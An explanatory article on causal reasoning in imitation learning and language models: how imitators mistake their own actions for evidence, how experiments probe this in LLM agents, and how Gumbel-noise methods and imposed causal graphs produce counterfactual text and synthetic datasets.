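Ortega and colleagues simulated the problem with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The imitator is given all these figures but not which machine is best.

Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss cuts the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But an expert is six times more likely to play machine 3 if it is the best than if another machine is. An imitator that conditions on its own action as well as the loss therefore doubles the original odds.

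In three runs of 20 rounds each, the imitator that conditioned on its actions played the best machine 0, 17 and 1 times. In the first run, it played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won five times. When it treated its actions as interventions, it played the best machine 14, 8 and 12 times. Across the last five rounds of each run, it did so in 14 of 15. Three runs only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic explains it.

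### Training on the right signals

These simulations used known probabilities. A trained network usually has no separate factor P(a | θ) to delete, so Ortega and colleagues propose changing the training instead.

Factual teaching is used for observations. The network predicts what will happen, and the loss is high if it gave the actual result a low probability. Counterfactual teaching is used for actions. The network predicts what the expert would do, then samples an action of its own, which goes into the record. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done at that point. The loss is high if the network gave the expert's action a low probability, and the expert's action is then discarded.

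The actions in the record now come from the network, which had no access to θ, so they carry no information about θ beyond what the earlier observations gave. In the two-box game, the network would open boxes at random, find the prize half the time and learn to predict a 0.5 chance of finding it. Ortega and colleagues prove that, with a flexible enough network, this training leads to predictions that treat all past actions as interventions, but they did not test this result on a trained network.

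The method needs an expert who is present throughout training. Recordings can't replace the expert, because if the network opens the left box when the recorded expert opened the right one, the recording no longer shows what happens next. Switching to a recording that starts with the left box doesn't help, since the prize may have been somewhere else in that one, and more recordings of the same kind would have the same problem. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from recordings alone requires assumptions about the hidden information. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, make such assumptions and use the earlier history as an instrument, roughly a variable that affects the cause but is unrelated to the hidden confounder. Their method outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated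 control tasks.

Douglas and colleagues retrain the model on its own games instead of using an expert. They tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five varied. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the lock opened when they finished flipping switches. A small network trained on their games learned to predict that the lock would open after its own guesses too.

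Retraining the network on its own attempts, labelled as failures when they failed, made its predictions about its guesses more accurate but barely improved the guesses. The gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, on a measure where 0 means they agree, while the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. A network trained only on random play opened 0.05 percent, so starting from the experts' games was still worthwhile.

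A similar error can affect a model's predictions about its own later moves. In another of Douglas and colleagues' games, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among winners who played at random, two thirds started with hearts, so a model asked to play like a winner will usually start with hearts. Yet if it started with diamonds, it would choose diamonds twice more and win. Its first move is based on random players, who often started with diamonds and then lost by choosing hearts. Retraining the model on its own wins raises the probability of starting with diamonds from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on optimal play in games of this kind.

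### When the error vanishes

Conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same answer if the model has seen everything relevant that the expert saw. If the boxes were glass, for example, the model would know where the prize was, and its own choice would add no information. The difference is also small if later observations soon reveal the hidden information. Conditioning is also correct if the action determines the hidden variable, as when someone puts the prize in whichever box the player picks, because the action then causes the prize's location.

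The error is therefore most likely when a model imitates people who knew more than it does and gets little feedback. According to Douglas and colleagues, a larger network doesn't help by itself, because even a model that predicts the experts perfectly makes the error. But developers already train language models on their own outputs when they turn them into assistants, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Douglas and colleagues expect this to reduce the error.

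### Tests on language-model agents

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, but none separates a hidden cause from other explanations. The closest, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), found that language models became more confident in an answer when they could see that they had already given it, although they had received no new information. They were then less likely to change it when given contrary advice. We would expect this from a model that counts its own answer as evidence, but a general tendency towards consistency could produce the same result.

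Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models slot-machine games with ten options. They filled the record of play with random choices, then repeated the last one up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, picked the most frequent option 96 percent of the time, even when its rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 percent of the time, but it settled too early on the best option it had tried. In ordinary play, it tried only about 65 percent of the ten options in 50 rounds.

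Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from training on other people's data. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and rewards made them explore more, but still too little. It is harder to explain why the larger model copied less. Perhaps it inferred from the record that whoever was choosing had no special knowledge, in which case the choices would no longer be evidence of anything. These are small models from 2024, so the figures may be a poor guide to the agents in use now.

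*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) edited the reasoning that agents had written while moving around a simple grid. The edits strongly redirected the agents' actions, so words that an agent did not write can steer it much as its own would. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined agents that kept wrong beliefs after observing evidence against them. Adding a description of the true situation to the record corrected the beliefs, and the agents succeeded much more often. This fits the point about informative observations, although the wrong beliefs may not have come from the agents' own actions.

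### Rerunning a text with the same noise

A person who changes one word of a generated text and asks the model to continue is performing an intervention. To find out what the model would have written in that particular case, we also need to keep its noise. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this by writing the sampling of each token as an equation:

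T_i := the token t with the largest value of log p_i(t) + U_i(t)

Here p_i(t) is the probability the network gives token t at position i, based on all the earlier tokens. U_i(t) is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, separately for each possible token at each position. We can compute it as −ln(−ln V), with V uniform between 0 and 1. Picking the token with the largest sum ln p_i(t) + U_i(t) selects each token with exactly the probability the network assigned to it.

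Suppose a model has written "Dogs chase cats", and we change the second word to "fear". The first word stays the same because its equation contains only its own noise. In general, no token's equation contains a later token, so the proof about descendants applies. If we instead conditioned on "fear", by generating many sentences and keeping those with "fear" in second place, many of them might start with something other than "Dogs".

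For the third word, we keep the noise and recalculate the probabilities. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after "Dogs chase" and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 after "Dogs fear".

| Third word | Noise | Sum after "Dogs chase" | Sum after "Dogs fear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.4 | −0.11 | −1.21 |
| cars | 0.9 | −0.30 | −0.71 |
| thunder | 0.1 | −2.20 | −0.41 |

"Thunder" now has the largest sum instead of "cats", so the counterfactual sentence is "Dogs fear thunder". If the noise for "cats" had been 2, "cats" would have had the largest sum both times. Chatzi and colleagues know the noise because they store the state of the random number generator.

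If we have only the text, we can infer a range of noise values that would have produced it. In this example, "Dogs chase cats" would become "Dogs fear thunder" with probability 0.61, "Dogs fear cats" with probability 0.33 and "Dogs fear cars" with probability 0.06. But these figures depend on the sampling method. A program could lay the three probabilities end to end on a line and pick a point with a single random number. It would write each sentence with the same probability as before, but with the words in the table's order, each of the three counterfactuals would have probability 1/3. The two coin models raise the same difficulty, but here we can read the program to see which method it uses.

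The Gumbel method favours the original text through a property called counterfactual stability. A different token can replace the original one only if its probability has risen relative to the original's. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. When they reused the original noise, it followed the original for several sentences before changing, and a sad ending became a happy one. Though the name was irrelevant to the plot, changing it slightly altered the model's probabilities, and one different word led to others. The researchers also changed a random token in answers to 2,000 questions. For both models they tested, the rest of the answer stayed closer to the original when they reused the noise than when they drew new noise.

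### Changing the model instead of a word

In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use the same equations to ask what a text would have been if the model had been different. They infer the noise from the original text and reuse it when they run the altered model. The model's weights are a cause of every generated token, so changing them can change the whole text after the prompt.

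One test used GPT-2 XL, an older model, with its weights edited to place the Louvre in Rome. Ideally, the edit would leave sentences about other subjects unchanged, but continuations of Wikipedia sentences changed by about 10 to 15 percent when regenerated, measured by the edits needed to turn one version into the other. The other techniques tested changed the text more. When 75 texts that had placed the Louvre in Paris were regenerated, only 54.6 percent of the new versions said Rome, and other details changed too. One text that had dated the museum to 1308 now said that Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108.

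Keeping the noise for each token doesn't always preserve the meaning of an agent's choice. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, and option 2 had meant facing the lion, the old noise would still favour the token "2", although the agent had been cautious with the bear. The researchers instead infer noise for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious, and then choose an action that fits.

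They tested this on 250 short biographies by altering GPT-2 XL so that it wrote about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4 percent of cases with their method and in 40 percent with noise for each token. The comparison favours their method because it was set up to preserve professions. When another language model chose which features to preserve, the rates were 12 and 38 percent. A low rate is an improvement only if gender shouldn't affect profession in the counterfactual, which depends on the causal graph.

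### Word order and causal order

The rule that earlier tokens stay fixed follows the order of the text, and a text can mention an effect before its cause. If we change "wet" to "dry" in "The road is wet because it rained", the model has to rewrite what follows and may say that the sun was shining, so the intervention on the road has changed the weather. In "It rained, so the road is wet", the same change leaves the rain unchanged because it was mentioned first. Both results are correct about what the model would have written, but the intervention on the road preserves its cause only in the second.

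This can happen even when a model fits the data well, as with the two models for X and Y. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that infers rain from how slippery the pavement is. The model can fit the observations perfectly but would give the wrong answer if somebody dried the pavement.

The problem affects one of Chatzi and colleagues' own experiments. They had models invent census records and then changed a person's sex or race, keeping the noise the same. With Llama 3, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. This association was not visible in the original records, where the two groups had the same median income. But the records list income before education, so changing a person's income could change their education, but not the reverse. Chatzi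 and colleagues acknowledge that such counterfactuals may not match people's understanding of cause and effect.

### Imposing a graph on a language model

In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, Bynum and Cho (2024) avoid depending on word order by controlling what the model reads. Each variable is a sentence with a blank and a short list of ways to fill it. The program goes through the variables in causal order. For each one, it shows the language model only the sentences for that variable's parents, looks up the probability of each listed option and draws one.

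In one example, the variables include the weather, whether a runner goes to the gym or runs outside, and whether the runner's marathon time improves. In one graph, the weather affects the other two. In a second, deliberately absurd graph, the other two affect the weather. GPT-2 produced data that fitted each graph. In the data for the first graph, comparing only cases with the same weather weakened the correlation between exercise and marathon time, as expected when the weather is a common cause. In the data for the second, the same comparison strengthened the correlation, as can happen when the weather is a common effect. The causal direction therefore came from the graph, even when it contradicted what the model had learned about weather from its training data.

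To intervene, the program fills in one sentence itself. For a counterfactual, it also copies every non-descendant of that sentence from the original case and regenerates the descendants with new random numbers. Sending the runner to the gym does not change the weather in the first graph but may change it in the second. The program keeps background facts such as the names in the example, but because the random numbers are new, it preserves less of the original case than Chatzi and colleagues' method does.

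Bynum and Cho used this to create thousands of data sets about breast cancer treatment, each with 14 variables and known answers, to test methods that estimate causal effects. Methods designed for causal questions did better than others, but even the best had trouble estimating effects on individual patients. Bynum and Cho warn that one language model generates all the variables, so what it learned in training could act as a common cause that the graph leaves out.
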